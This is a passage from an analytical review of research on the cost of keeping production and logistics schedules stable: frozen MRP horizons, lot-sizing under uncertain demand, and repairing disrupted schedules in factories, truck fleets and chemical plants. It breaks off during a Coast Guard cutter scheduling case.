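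In one setting, holding a unit for one period costs 1 and a setup costs 40. A new setup costs another 20 if it falls in the first period of the plan, and this surcharge shrinks by 2 with each later period. Suppose that after a forecast revision, an extra setup would save 50 in holding costs, for a net gain of 10 before the surcharge. In the first period the surcharge exceeds the gain, so the factory keeps its schedule and gives up the 10. In the eighth period the surcharge is only 6, so the factory makes the change.

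Kazan and colleagues simulated 1,040 periods, with planning horizons of 4 to 16 periods. In one experiment, forecasts never changed once made, so the only new information each period was the demand for one more period at the end of the horizon. Even with a six-period horizon, every method kept setup and holding costs very close to those of a planner who knows the whole future. Plain Wagner-Whitin, which ignores the charges for changing the plan, had the lowest setup and holding costs in almost all cases but the highest total cost, charges included, in every case. Its high total is partly a result of the study's design, since Kazan and colleagues chose the charges themselves and plain Wagner-Whitin doesn't try to avoid them. The setup and holding costs are more informative, and stability usually raised them, but not by much.

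In another experiment, every forecast changed in every period. With a setup cost of 40, plain Wagner-Whitin's setup and holding costs were now at least 20 percent above the perfect-knowledge minimum, and every method's total cost was more than 70 percent above it. These gaps show that bad forecasts can cost a factory far more than reluctance to change its schedule, even when the factory is free to change everything. They don't measure the cost of stability, because no real planner has perfect knowledge.

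### Freezing when demand is known

In *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems*, Blackburn, Kropp and Millen (1986) compared five remedies: freezing the schedule, charging for changes, holding safety stock, forecasting beyond the planning horizon, and *lot-for-lot* ordering of components, in which the factory makes exactly the parts each order needs, without batching them. They varied the lot-sizing method, horizon length, costs and product structure, but left out demand uncertainty. Freezing and charging for changes did best under most conditions. Safety stock and lot-for-lot ordering were not cost-effective. Greenwood notes that safety stock did make the schedules more stable, but required relatively large inventories. Lot-for-lot ordering presumably failed because every small order needs its own setup.

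Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987) found that freezing up to 50 percent of the planning horizon had only "a marginal effect on production and inventory cost" under a wide range of conditions. Their study, *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, varied the length of the freeze, the length of the horizon and the method of freezing. Costs presumably start to rise somewhere beyond 50 percent, since the finding covers only freezes up to that length.

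Kazan and colleagues' experiment with unchanging forecasts suggests why the effect was so small. If demand is known, two successive plans differ only because the new one includes one more period at the end. That extra period is more likely to change the last lots than the first ones. Freezing the first half of the plan therefore mostly fixes decisions that re-optimization would not have changed. If this explanation is right, the cost should rise once the freeze reaches the later lots, whose best size depends on demand beyond the horizon.

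But freezing more of the schedule does not always raise costs. Zhao and Lee (1993), in *Freezing the master production schedule for material requirements planning systems*, simulated a factory that makes two products to stock, each with its own components. With known demand, freezing a larger share of the horizon lowered both total cost and instability and did not affect service to customers. The best choice was to freeze the entire horizon. Zhao and Lee (1996) point out that Sridharan and colleagues had modelled only the master schedule, which probably explains the difference in results. Revising that schedule also shifts component lots, so a revision that saves a little on the finished product may cost more in extra setups and leftover parts.

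Nathan and Venkataraman (1998), in *Determination of master production schedule replanning frequency*, got a similar result when they modelled the master schedule of a real paint company with several production lines, limited capacity and minimum inventories. They assumed that demand was known. The cheapest arrangement was to plan three months ahead and re-plan every two months, which has much the same effect as freezing two-thirds of every plan.

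### Freezing when demand is uncertain

When Zhao and Lee introduced forecast errors, freezing a larger share still made the schedule more stable, but now it often raised total cost and lowered service. They concluded that a company facing uncertain demand has to weigh cost, stability and service against one another when choosing the share.

Kadipasaoglu and Sridharan (1995) reached a result more favourable to freezing in *Alternative approaches for reducing schedule instability in multistage manufacturing under demand uncertainty*. They too simulated products with several levels of components, and compared freezing with safety stock of the finished product and with lot-for-lot ordering of components. Freezing reduced both instability and cost the most as the frozen period lengthened to cover the *cumulative lead time*, the total time needed to buy the raw materials and complete every production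 stage in sequence. Its effect also varied least with the product, the costs and the degree of uncertainty.

These two results may conflict less than they seem to. Within the cumulative lead time, the factory can raise output only if it already has spare parts or pays to rush new ones, so a freeze of that length mostly prevents changes that would be expensive anyway. A freeze that covers the whole horizon may also prevent changes that the factory has plenty of time to make. Zhao and Lee measured the freeze as a share of the horizon, so their results do not test this explanation directly.

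*The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling* (Lin, Krajewski and colleagues, 1994) found that the cheapest freeze was at least as long as the product's cumulative lead time when schedule changes were expensive, and as short as possible when changes cost a tenth as much. The study used Lin and Krajewski's 1992 model to estimate the total cost of a single product made to stock, with a cumulative lead time of 12 periods in a simple version and 21 in a complex one. The total includes setup and holding costs, the cost of changing the schedule, and the cost of enough safety stock for a 90 percent chance of not running out during the freeze.

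The cost of stability, as defined earlier, excludes the cost of changing the plan, so the results with cheap changes approximate it. In those results, a longer freeze loses money because the factory has to hold more safety stock. Freezing therefore saves money in this model only by avoiding changes.

Lin and colleagues also found that larger forecast errors raised total cost but had little effect on the best freeze length, because the errors increased both the safety stock and the size of the schedule changes. Their model assumes a factory with spare capacity, and the finding may hold only in that case. Xie, Lee and Zhao simulated a factory with limited capacity and found that forecast errors did affect which freezing rules worked best.

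### How a restriction can lower cost

A freeze can reduce costs even if the cost of changes is left out. It cannot reduce the forecast cost at any single re-plan, because the unrestricted optimizer could have chosen the frozen plan. But the factory's actual costs depend on what customers order, which may differ from the forecast.

Suppose a factory plans to make 100 units for one week, and the forecast then rises to 130. A second production run for the extra 30 units costs 60. If the factory skips the run and customers want the units, the shortage costs 5 per unit, or 150. If the factory makes them and demand turns out to be 100, it pays 30 to hold them until the following week, on top of the 60 for the run.

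| | Demand is 130 | Demand is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the new forecast | 60 | 90 |
| Keep the frozen plan | 150 | 0 |

An optimizer that treats the new forecast as certain adds the run, because adding it costs 60 and leaving it out costs 150. But if only 40 percent of such revisions prove right, following them costs 78 on average and ignoring them costs 60. The two policies cost the same when half the revisions prove right, and freezing the plan costs more when more than half do.

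Two other findings by Zhao and Lee fit this account. When demand was known, a long planning horizon gave lower cost and instability than one half as long, but when demand was uncertain, the shorter horizon was better on cost, stability and service. More information about the future can hurt a planner who treats every figure as exact, though it should not hurt one who knows how unreliable it is. Re-planning less often also improved cost, stability and service, but it did so even when demand was known, so bad forecasts cannot be the whole explanation.

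The evidence on whether a factory should re-plan less often is mixed. *Scheduling instability, service level and cost in a material requirements planning system* (2002) found that with more accurate forecasts, frequent re-planning helped reduce total cost and improve service. We would expect this from the example, since revisions that usually prove right are worth following.

A freeze is also a crude protection against false forecasts, because it blocks correct revisions along with false ones. An optimizer can instead prepare for several possible levels of demand. *Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization* (Schlenkrich, Seiringer and colleagues, 2024) tests this in simulated factories whose customers keep revising their orders. The program draws between 10 and 50 demand scenarios and looks for the plan with the lowest average cost. Its quantities for the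 first few weeks must be the same in every scenario, as if those weeks were frozen. But the factory commits only to the current week, and the program replans the rest a week later.

In heavily loaded factories without safety stock, this method cut costs by up to 68 percent. When the factories held safety stock, an optimizer that relied on the latest forecast alone did better. The 68 percent reduction came from planning for several outcomes, and a real freeze would not necessarily achieve a similar one. Still, the result suggests that part of what a freeze saves in a simulation may come from correcting a planning method that relies too heavily on its forecasts.

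### Fixed dates or fixed quantities

A revision can change when the factory places an order or how much it orders. Tunc, Kilic and colleagues (2013), in *A simple approach for assessing the cost of system nervousness*, proposed measuring the two separately by comparing three policies:

- decide in every period whether to order and how much
- fix all the order dates at the start, but choose each quantity when its date arrives
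- fix all the dates and all the quantities at the start

They concluded that a company can eliminate changes of date at a minor cost, but not changes of quantity. They also reported that changes of date are usually considered the more critical problem in practice.

Dural-Selcuk, Kilic and colleagues (2016) simulated the same three policies in *A comparison of non-stationary stochastic lot-sizing strategies*, using one product over 24 periods with an average demand of 100 units per period. Their 216 test cases combine six demand patterns, including steady, seasonal and erratic ones, with different levels of uncertainty, ordering costs and shortage costs. The table shows how much more each fixed plan cost than the best fully flexible policy. Uncertainty is the standard deviation of demand as a percentage of its average.

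| Fixed at the start | All cases | Uncertainty 10% | Uncertainty 30% | Cost per order 250 | Cost per order 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates only | 1.6% | 0.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Dates and quantities | 12.9% | 5.2% | 21.2% | 25.0% | 4.3% |

Fixing both dates and quantities cost about 60 percent more in the worst case. If only the dates are fixed, the factory can correct an error by buying more or less at the next order. Fixed quantities prevent this correction, so errors accumulate until the end of the plan.

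Dural-Selcuk and colleagues then let the planner recompute the dates and quantities in every period and carry out only the current decision. The extra cost fell from 12.9 percent to 0.5 percent. This freely revised plan is the right baseline for measuring the cost of stability. Fixing dates and quantities costs roughly 12 percent more than this baseline, and fixing only the dates costs a little over 1 percent more.

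A well-computed schedule with fixed dates cost 1.6 percent more than the best policy, while two approximate rules that could change both dates and quantities cost 3.9 and 4.9 percent more. A company may therefore save more by improving its planning method than by keeping the freedom to revise its plan.

The figures for fixed quantities probably overstate what an ordinary freeze would cost, because a commitment for 24 periods is much stricter than a freeze on the next few. The design also rules out any saving from a freeze. The planner knows the true probabilities of demand from the start and later learns only how much stock is left. With no false forecasts to ignore, a fixed plan can at best match the flexible one.

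### What happens to customers

The next table collects the results on freezing. Dural-Selcuk and colleagues compare each fixed plan with the best flexible policy, and the other studies compare a longer freeze with a shorter one or none. For the older studies, the table gives the direction of each effect. A dash marks a missing value.

| Study | Demand | Frozen share | Cost | Instability | Service level |
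|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sridharan and colleagues | Known | Up to 50% of horizon | Marginal effect | – | – |
| Zhao and Lee | Known | Up to 100% of horizon | Lower | Lower | Unchanged |
| Zhao and Lee | Uncertain | Up to 100% of horizon | Often higher | Lower | Often lower |
| Kadipasaoglu and Sridharan | Uncertain | Cumulative lead time | Lower | Lower | – |
| Lin and colleagues, expensive changes | Uncertain | Cumulative lead time or more | Lower | Lower | Held at 90% |
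| Lin and colleagues, cheap changes | Uncertain | Cumulative lead time or more | Higher | Lower | Held at 90% |
| Dural-Selcuk and colleagues, dates | Uncertain | 100% of order dates | +1.6% | No changes of date | Shortages priced into cost |
| Dural-Selcuk and colleagues, dates and quantities | Uncertain | 100% of the plan | +12.9% | No changes | Shortages priced into cost |

Freezing a plan can hurt customer service even when it doesn't raise costs. In the example of the 30 extra units, the freeze is cheaper if 40 percent of revisions prove right, but it leaves customers short in those 40 percent of cases, while following the forecast never leaves them short.

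Zhao and Lee counted every shortage as a lost sale in their simulations. Freezing the whole horizon gave the most stable schedule but the worst service, while freezing a quarter of the periods gave the best service. Freezing particular orders cost less than freezing whole periods in most cases. Sridharan and colleagues had also found that freezing orders was better.

Safety stock can protect customers from much of this. In work published between 1989 and 1994, Sridharan and LaForge found that freezing part of the schedule may reduce service only slightly if the factory holds safety stock. Lin and colleagues use safety stock to hold service at 90 percent, so a longer freeze raises inventory cost in their results. In the 2002 simulations, service depended most on safety stock, forecast accuracy and lead time, while the length of the freeze was among the strongest influences on cost and instability.

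The measured cost of a freeze depends on the cost researchers assign to a shortage. In tests by Dural-Selcuk and colleagues, fixing dates and quantities cost 8.4 percent more than the best policy when each missing unit cost 2 per period, and 17.2 percent more when it cost 10. For a factory that would lose customers over a late delivery, the increase will probably be nearer the higher figure, or above it.

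### Evidence from real factories

Most of these numbers come from simulated factories. Greenwood complained in 2001 that almost all research on schedule changes relied on simulation and had no data on the benefits in real factories, which made it hard to convince companies to change their procedures. His own data from Hamilton Sundstrand concern the opposite problem, a schedule that changed too much. From early 2000, overdue supplier deliveries rose steadily. Unfinished products piled up and the company's own deliveries ran late.

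The company suspected that schedule changes were the largest single cause. It generally required suppliers to stock one to two months' demand of each part, and Greenwood concluded that they would need significantly more to deliver reliably under such a schedule. He did not test a freeze, so his data cannot show what one would have cost. But the data suggest that simulations that count only the factory's own setups and stock omit a cost that instability imposes on suppliers.

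Recent work still depends on models. *Release Date Optimization in MRP Using Clearing Functions* (2025) compares MRP with a method that adjusts order release dates to the factory's workload. In preliminary runs with short planning horizons, nervousness unpredictably changed how the two methods compared, so the final experiments used a horizon of 21 periods. The older simulations may be similarly sensitive to their settings, so a result from a single horizon length or product structure deserves some caution.

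*Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) says the cost of unstable forecasts is generally difficult to quantify. To get an exact figure, it uses a deliberately simple case, a seller of one perishable product who can place orders in each of the three periods before the product goes on sale. Unsold units become worthless and shortages lose revenue, so every forecast change has a calculable cost. A real factory would also have to put a price on rushed parts, idle workers and suppliers who stop trusting the schedule.

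## What does repairing a disrupted schedule with few changes cost?

A company adopts a frozen horizon before it knows what will go wrong. Once a machine has stopped, the planner only has to decide how much of the remaining schedule to rearrange. Researchers can measure the effect of that choice fairly directly by giving the same disrupted schedule to several re-planning methods, counting the decisions each method changes, and comparing the resulting schedules.

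Measuring the loss from limiting changes requires at least one method that ignores the old plan. Not every repair method provides this comparison. Phillips and colleagues, for example, repair timetables by keeping everything outside a small neighbourhood fixed, so their method does not also produce a freely optimized timetable.

### A factory that makes rooms

In *SLAB*, Zhang, Kannan and Zhang (2026) simulated a factory with 25 stations that makes room-sized modules for tall buildings. Each module goes through 22 operations. The concrete has to cure for 24 to 48 hours after casting, and there are similar waits after waterproofing and each coat of paint, but the station can work on other modules during these waits. The objective is to minimize the makespan. The order of operations comes from a Singapore government guidebook, but the guidebook gives no durations, so the processing times and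 the number of stations are estimates.

The original plan comes from a neural network that Zhang and colleagues trained by trial and error to choose the next operation and its station. They trained it to minimize the makespan, with no term for stability. A single disruption occurs after the factory has committed to 40 percent of the operations. Either the network then re-plans the rest, or a conventional solver, CP-SAT, does so with a penalty of w hours for each change. Moving an operation to another station counts as one change, and moving its start by more than an hour counts as another, so a single operation can count twice.

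The next table gives the solver's results for 30 orders of ten modules. In one experiment, a wait lasts twice as long as planned. In the other, the busiest station breaks down for about two hours. The third column appears to compare each makespan with that of the old plan, since the runs that change nothing show 0.0 percent. The last column's baseline is the run with w = 0, in which the solver ignores the old plan.

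| Disruption | w (hours) | Makespan against old plan | Changes | Cost of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait doubled | 0 | +3.8% | 171.1 | – |
| Wait doubled | 0.5 | +5.1% | 8.9 | 1.3% |
| Wait doubled | 2 | +5.7% | 7.9 | 1.8% |
| Wait doubled | 8 | +6.2% | 7.6 | 2.3% |
| Breakdown | 0 | −1.6% | 163.1 | – |
| Breakdown | 0.5 | −0.1% | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| Breakdown | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 1.6% |

After the breakdown, each of the tested penalties keeps the old plan almost intact. The unrestricted solver found a schedule 1.6 percent shorter than the old plan, so keeping the old plan gives up about three hours out of roughly 211. Zhang and colleagues say that keeping it does not lengthen the makespan, which is true if the comparison is with the old plan.

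The solver could improve on the old plan because that plan was not optimal. A breakdown only removes options, so it can't make the best possible schedule shorter. If the factory had started with an optimal plan, no re-optimization could have beaten it. Over the full set of 100 ten-module orders, the network's schedules were on average 4.0 percent longer than the ones the solver found in five minutes. Re-planning after the breakdown let the solver correct some of this excess, so the 1.6 percent reflects faults that were already in the plan when the station broke down.

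The doubled wait is different because it lengthens the schedule by 3.8 percent even if the solver can change everything. The smallest penalty, half an hour, then avoids 162 of the 171 changes and adds about 2.7 hours to the makespan, or one minute per avoided change. Raising the penalty to eight hours avoids only one or two more changes, and each adds almost two hours to the makespan.

The figure of one minute probably understates a little how much stability lengthens the schedule. With w at zero, the solver incurs no penalty for moving an operation to another station that is just as good, so many of the 171 changes may do nothing to shorten the makespan. A penalty of a few seconds per change would remove those changes and leave only the ones the shorter schedule needs, but the smallest positive penalty in the experiment was half an hour.

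The results also show that the theoretical bound on the loss can be loose. With a penalty of half an hour per change and 162 avoided changes, the bound is 81 hours, about thirty times the actual loss.

### Fifty modules

An order of fifty modules has 1,100 operations, and the solver can no longer find the best schedule in the 30 seconds allowed for each re-plan. The next table gives averages over 20 orders and includes the neural network, which re-plans in about four seconds. Because the unrestricted solver run is not always the best here, the last column compares each result with the shortest average makespan in that experiment.

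| Disruption | Method | Makespan against old plan | Changes | Loss against best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait doubled | Neural network | 0.0% | 273.8 | – |
| Wait doubled | Solver, w = 0 | +0.5% | 246.7 | 0.5% |
| Wait doubled | Solver, w = 0.5 | +1.1% | 29.5 | 1.1% |
| Wait doubled | Solver, w = 2 | +1.1% | 17.4 | 1.1% |
| Breakdown | Neural network | +0.2% | 401.5 | 0.4% |
| Breakdown | Solver, w = 0 | −0.2% | 61.0 | – |
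| Breakdown | Solver, w = 0.5 | +0.1% | 6.8 | 0.3% |
| Breakdown | Solver, w = 1 | +0.4% | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| Breakdown | Solver, w = 2 | +1.0% | 6.7 | 1.2% |

After the breakdown, the solver with a half-hour penalty made about 7 changes, and its schedule was 0.1 percent longer than the old plan. The network made about 400 changes, and its schedule finished slightly later. The penalized solver's schedule was 0.3 percent longer than the unrestricted solver's, or a little over an hour in a schedule of about 412 hours.

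After the doubled wait, making fewer changes did lengthen the schedule. The network made about 274 changes and kept the delay from pushing back the finish. The solver with a half-hour penalty made about 30 changes and finished four and a half hours later, or 1.1 percent. The solver's own unrestricted run, against which the loss would be only 0.6 percent, evidently stopped too early to serve as a baseline, because its schedule was longer than the one the network found.

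The 1.1 percent loss could be too high or too low, because the solver did not prove any fifty-module schedule optimal with w at 0 or 0.5. The loss would be larger if an even shorter schedule exists, but a better solver might also find a shorter schedule with only 30 changes, which would reduce it.

The breakdown results with w = 2 show the effect of the time limit. A higher penalty should never lead to more changes, yet this run has both more changes and a longer makespan than the run with w = 1. The solver finished 18 of the 20 orders, and the two unfinished ones presumably raise the average. Differences of a few tenths of a percent in this table may mean little.

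The time limit also made the unrestricted solver more stable. After the breakdown, it made 61 changes to a fifty-module schedule, compared with 163 to a ten-module schedule. It started its search from the old plan with delayed start times and could not move far from it in 30 seconds. Planning departments that stop their solvers early may get some unintended stability in the same way.

High penalties for changing the plan made the solver faster because they rule out most alternatives early in the search. After the breakdown, the solver used its full 30 seconds with w at 0.5 but averaged 4 seconds with w at 2.

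Making more changes to a schedule does not guarantee an earlier finish. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple rule that always starts the shortest available operation next. Over six kinds of disruption, the rule made an average of 914 changes to the fifty-module schedules, compared with 563 for the network, but its schedules ended 10 to 12 hours later.

### Keeping the old order of work

The simplest repair is a *right shift*, which keeps every operation at its original station and in its original order, and only delays start times. A foreman can do this without an optimizer. The next table shows how much longer right-shifted schedules were, on average, than those from the best re-planning method tested. The percentages are calculated from the mean makespans of 100 ten-module orders and 20 fifty-module orders.

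| Disruption | 10 modules | 50 modules |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest station stops for about two hours | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| One operation takes half as long again | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Customer cancels a module | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| One wait doubles | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Material for one module arrives late | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Urgent module arrives | 44% | 31% |

The urgent module stands out because it adds a new job. Even in an uncrowded factory, a module takes about 170 hours from its first operation to its last, and waits make up much of that time. If the old operations keep their places, the new module presumably must queue behind them at one station after another, and its own waits begin only after that. Letting it go ahead of a few other modules early on avoids most of the delay.

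The loss also depends on how long a disruption lasts. Zhang and colleagues repeated the breakdown with outages of 8 and 24 hours. For ten modules, the loss from a right shift rose from 1.6 percent to 2.0 percent with the 8-hour outage and 7.5 percent with the 24-hour outage. For fifty modules, it rose from 0.3 percent to 1.1 and then 4.0 percent. The factory could absorb most of a short stop in its idle time, but a day-long stop delayed too many modules.

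A right shift can change many start times. After the two-hour breakdown, it changed about 126 in the fifty-module schedules, while the solver with a small penalty made about 7 changes. A right shift keeps every station's order of work, so a delay passes from each operation to the next. The solver can instead move an operation to another station, which counts as a change but may prevent a hundred others. A company that defines stability as keeping the sequence may therefore get both longer schedules and more changed start times.

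Errors spread over the whole schedule can do more harm than a single breakdown. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied every wait at random around its planned length. One method kept the original stations and sequence and shifted only the start times. The other re-planned with the neural network as each wait became known.

| Typical error in each wait | 10 modules: extra hours from keeping the order | 50 modules: extra hours from keeping the order |
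|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 (about 3%) | 14.4 (about 3%) |
| 20% | 12.2 (about 6%) | 37.5 (about 9%) |
| 30% | 17.2 (about 8%) | 59.1 (about 14%) |

With re-planning, the network's makespans stayed within 0.32 percent of those it reached when it knew all the waits in advance. The uncertainty therefore added very little time, and nearly all the extra hours came from keeping the original sequence. A fifty-module order has about 163 waits, and each can make the planned sequence a little worse. But the experiment tested only two extremes, and a method that changed the sequence a few times, when the delays had become large, might have avoided much of the loss.

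### Log trucks in Canada

Abdellaoui and colleagues used a real company's data from 20 weeks of log-truck operations between October 2024 and January 2025, with 36 to 88 trucks available each week. They generated ten disruptions for each week, which gave them 200 recovery problems. The disruptions included closed roads, broken-down trucks, travel delays, and mills that needed more or less wood than expected.

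Because the dispatchers wanted a range of plans from the most stable to the cheapest, the program solved each problem several times with different deviation bounds. It had 15 minutes per disruption, and a single run could take up to three minutes, so the choice of bounds mattered. Abdellaoui and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them: evenly spaced values, repeatedly halving the interval in which the cost fell most, and a rule that a computer learned from practice disruptions.

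| Way of choosing the bounds | Runs that added a plan to the menu | Routing cost of cheapest plan, against plan before disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 32.7% | +6.34% |
| Repeated halving | 48.2% | +7.05% |
| Learned rule | 70.6% | +3.35% |

The 3.35 percent increase compares the cheapest recovery plan with the plan from before the disruption, so it does not measure the cost of stability. If a road has closed, part of the increase is unavoidable. The cheapest of the recovery plans offered is also the least stable, and the most stable one would normally cost more.

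The table still allows a rough estimate of how much more. All three methods begin by computing the same plan, the cheapest one with the fewest possible changes. This plan is on every menu, so it can't cost less than the cheapest plan on any of them. With repeated halving, the cheapest plan averaged 7.05 percent above the original cost, so the most stable plan averaged at least that. For the same disruptions, the learned rule found plans that averaged 3.35 percent above the original cost. Choosing the most stable plan over the cheapest one found therefore raised routing costs by at least 3.6 percent on average.

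A weakness of this estimate is that the routing cost leaves out the penalty for undelivered wood, so some of the cheaper plans may be cheaper partly because they deliver less. On the other hand, the learned rule did not necessarily find the cheapest plan, and the most stable plan may cost well over 7.05 percent more than the original. If deliveries were about equal, the true loss would be larger than 3.6 percent.

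Abdellaoui and colleagues show the full set of plans found for one disruption. Repeated halving found five plans close to the most stable one, and even the cheapest of them cost much more than the theoretical minimum. The learned rule used far larger bounds and found plans that came close to that minimum. Large savings therefore required many changes here, whereas a handful was nearly enough in the module factory. They chose this disruption to illustrate the difference between the methods, so it may not be typical.

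### When one disturbance follows another

The experiments so far measure the schedule after a single repair, except for the one with uncertain waits. Zheng and colleagues instead added up costs over ten days in four simulated chemical plants. The costs included starting batches, storing materials and delivering late. They tested each plant with five random sequences of disturbances, including breakdowns, slow batches and urgent orders. The planner learned of each disturbance at most 12 hours ahead.

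The baseline was to rebuild the whole schedule at fixed intervals, from every hour to every 12 hours. Costs were generally lower when the schedule changed more, but each further reduction in cost tended to take more changes than the one before.

But rebuilding the schedule more often did not always reduce the cost. In one sequence of disturbances, rebuilding every 12 hours gave both the lowest cost and the fewest changes of all twelve intervals. The optimizer treats the next few days as known, although it has data on only the first 12 hours of disturbances, so it may reorganize the plant for a situation that soon changes again. Re-planning less often can save money in this case, as a freeze can when forecasts are poor.

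Zheng and colleagues compared re-planning at these fixed intervals with their own, more selective method. In most of the 20 sequences, their method's cost was close to that of the best fixed interval, and in some it was lower than that of all twelve. In a few sequences, frequent rebuilding had a lower cost but changed the schedule much more.

These results show the direction of the effect but not its size, because Zheng and colleagues present them as charts without percentages. They also adjusted two of the method's settings by trial and error for the plant where the default settings did poorly, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it would in a new plant. The solver could stop once it was within 1 percent of the optimum, so small differences in cost between two intervals could come from that tolerance.

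### Changing moulds only between days

Some companies make sacrifices for predictability even if they never revise the plan. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Production Envelopes to Executable Schedules*, studied a smartphone-case manufacturer in Jiangsu, China, with 37 product types and 150 orders totalling more than 8.3 million units. A machine has to stop whenever workers change its mould. One scheduling method allowed mould changes at any time of day, while the other limited each machine to one mould per day, so that changes took place between days.

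On the main group of eight machines, the stricter rule raised the number of mould changes from 561 to 763 and the share of capacity lost to them from 4.1 to 4.6 percent. It also lets the factory know in advance when its machines will be down within a given plan. But the factory is not trying to preserve an existing plan when new data arrive, so the extra half percentage point of capacity is not lost to keeping a plan stable.

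The figure is also rough. The hours spent on mould changes rose 36 percent, from 140.2 to 190.8. If capacity were equal, that would raise the loss from 4.1 to about 5.6 percent. The hours also work out to 15 minutes per change, although Liu and colleagues state elsewhere that a mould change takes five hours.

All orders arrived on time under the stricter rule, which allowed mould changes only between days. Under the flexible method, which allowed them at any time, 73.3 percent arrived on time and 40 orders were late. Liu and colleagues included the flexible method to diagnose the effects of too much freedom on the shop floor, and it did not optimize the timing of mould changes. A good scheduler would never do worse with the extra freedom, because it could still choose to change moulds only between days. The comparison suggests that a simple restriction can protect a factory from a poor scheduling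 method, but it does not show that the restriction would help a good one.

### What makes the cost small or large?

The next table lists the results, including the number of changes in the stabler plan and in the plan used for comparison. A dash means no count is available.

| Study and disruption | Stabler plan | Changes | Cost of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 50 modules, two-hour breakdown | Small change penalty | 7 against 61 | 0.3% |
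| Zhang and colleagues, 50 modules, wait doubled | Small change penalty | 30 against 274 | 1.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 10 modules, wait doubled | Small change penalty | 9 against 171 | 1.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 10 modules, two-hour breakdown | Small change penalty | 0.2 against 163 | 1.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 50 modules, 24-hour breakdown | Old order kept | 485 against 664 | 4.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 50 modules, 30% error in every wait | Old order kept | – | About 14% |
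| Zhang and colleagues, 50 modules, urgent module | Old order kept | – | 31% |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues, 200 truck disruptions | Fewest possible changes | – | At least about 3.6% of routing cost |
| Zheng and colleagues, repeated disturbances | Less frequent rebuilding | Usually fewer | Usually positive, sometimes negative |
| Liu and colleagues, no disruption | Mould changes only between days | – | Not a cost of stability (0.5 points of capacity) |

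Keeping changes few adds little to the makespan when many plans are nearly equal. The module factory has several interchangeable stations for most operations, and modules spend much of their time waiting for concrete or paint to dry. A planner can therefore arrange the work in many ways with almost the same makespan, and some of these will be close to the old plan. This is probably why a penalty of half an hour could remove most of the changes while lengthening the makespan by about 1 percent or less in the larger orders. A factory with one station for each operation would have fewer alternatives.

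Local damage is also easier to repair with few changes. In the neural network's original schedules, the stations are busy only 17 percent of the time with ten modules and 42 percent with fifty. A two-hour breakdown fits into the idle time, and the solver only has to rearrange the operations around it. A 24-hour breakdown affects many modules that need the same station, so a planner loses more by keeping the old order.

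A disruption can cause a large delay even if keeping most of the old plan adds little to it. In ten-module orders, the longest route of any single module, including its waits, accounts for about 95 percent of the makespan, so doubling one of those waits will often lengthen the schedule however the planner rearranges it. With fifty modules the share is only 52 percent, and other work can fill the extra time. This explains why the doubled wait lengthened even the best ten-module schedules by 3.8 percent, while rescheduling could avoid any delay with fifty modules. Keeping most of the old plan added a similar amount in both cases, 1.3 percent with ten modules and 1.1 percent with fifty.

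Keeping a fixed sequence does more harm when capacity is tight, because a late module delays every module queued behind it unless the planner lets them pass. Under the shortest-operation rule, queuing accounts for 15 percent of modules' idle time in ten-module orders and 63 percent in fifty-module orders. The experiment with uncertain waits fits this pattern. With a typical error of 30 percent, the penalty for keeping the old sequence was about 8 percent with ten modules and 14 percent with fifty. That experiment doesn't isolate the effect of capacity, because the larger orders also contain more waits that can go wrong.

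New work can cause even larger losses, since the old plan has no place for it. The urgent module made the old order 31 to 44 percent longer than the best alternative. These losses are the largest in the table, but they come from a right shift, which a planner can easily improve on. With ten modules and a doubled wait, the average loss was 6.7 percent when the old order was kept and 1.3 percent under a small penalty that allowed about nine changes. The two averages cover different numbers of orders, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a few well-chosen changes avoid most of the loss from a rigid repair.

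The cost also depends on how good the old plan was. If it was nearly optimal and the disruption only removes options, as a breakdown does, re-optimization can't improve much on the old score. If the old plan was mediocre, or if a cancelled order makes a better plan possible, staying close to the old one means keeping its faults. Running the solver on the data from before the disruption, without a penalty for changes, shows how much better the old plan could have been.

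## Why did organizations choose the stabler plan?

The repair experiments score schedules on a computer, and nobody has to agree to the plans or carry them out. In an organization, managers can reject a revision however well it scores. In *Optimization and Persistence*, Brown and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School draw on models they built for the armed forces and companies. They call plan stability *persistence* and describe its absence as "one of the most common sources of complaints about optimization".

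Managers who received a revised plan often objected that they had already made commitments based on the earlier one, and said, "don't ask us to change our plans unless we have some compelling reason". This complaint can arise only after a model has been run at least twice. Brown and colleagues admit that in many of their own projects they left persistence out at first and noticed the omission only later. They believe that most modelers eventually deal with the problem by holding some decisions at their old values, and that few are proud of doing so.

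This is testimony from experienced practitioners, who did not count the complaints. But they do give figures for two of their projects.

### Sixteen Coast Guard cutters

Every week, the First District of the US Coast Guard, headquartered in Boston, had to assign each of its 16 cutters to patrol one of four areas, undergo maintenance, or stay at a lower state of readiness. *Scheduling Coast Guard District Cutters* (Brown, Dell and Farmer, 1996) describes CutS, a model that plans 13 weeks at a time. It minimizes the hours cutters spend travelling to their patrol areas, with penalties for missed patrols, badly timed maintenance and an unfair division of the work.

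Over four quarters beginning in spring 1991, manual schedules missed 19 required patrol weeks, while those from the CutS model missed 3. Even so, the district was slow to accept the model, and Brown and colleagues blame its schedule revisions.

The scheduler and the cutter captains had approved the summer 1994 schedule after slight changes. In it, one cutter, the Sanibel, was unavailable for three weeks from late July, but that period then moved back by three weeks. Given this single change, CutS returned a schedule with 52 *major changes*, each adding a patrol week to a cutter's schedule or removing one. They affected 11 of the 16 cutters and 12 of the 13 weeks.

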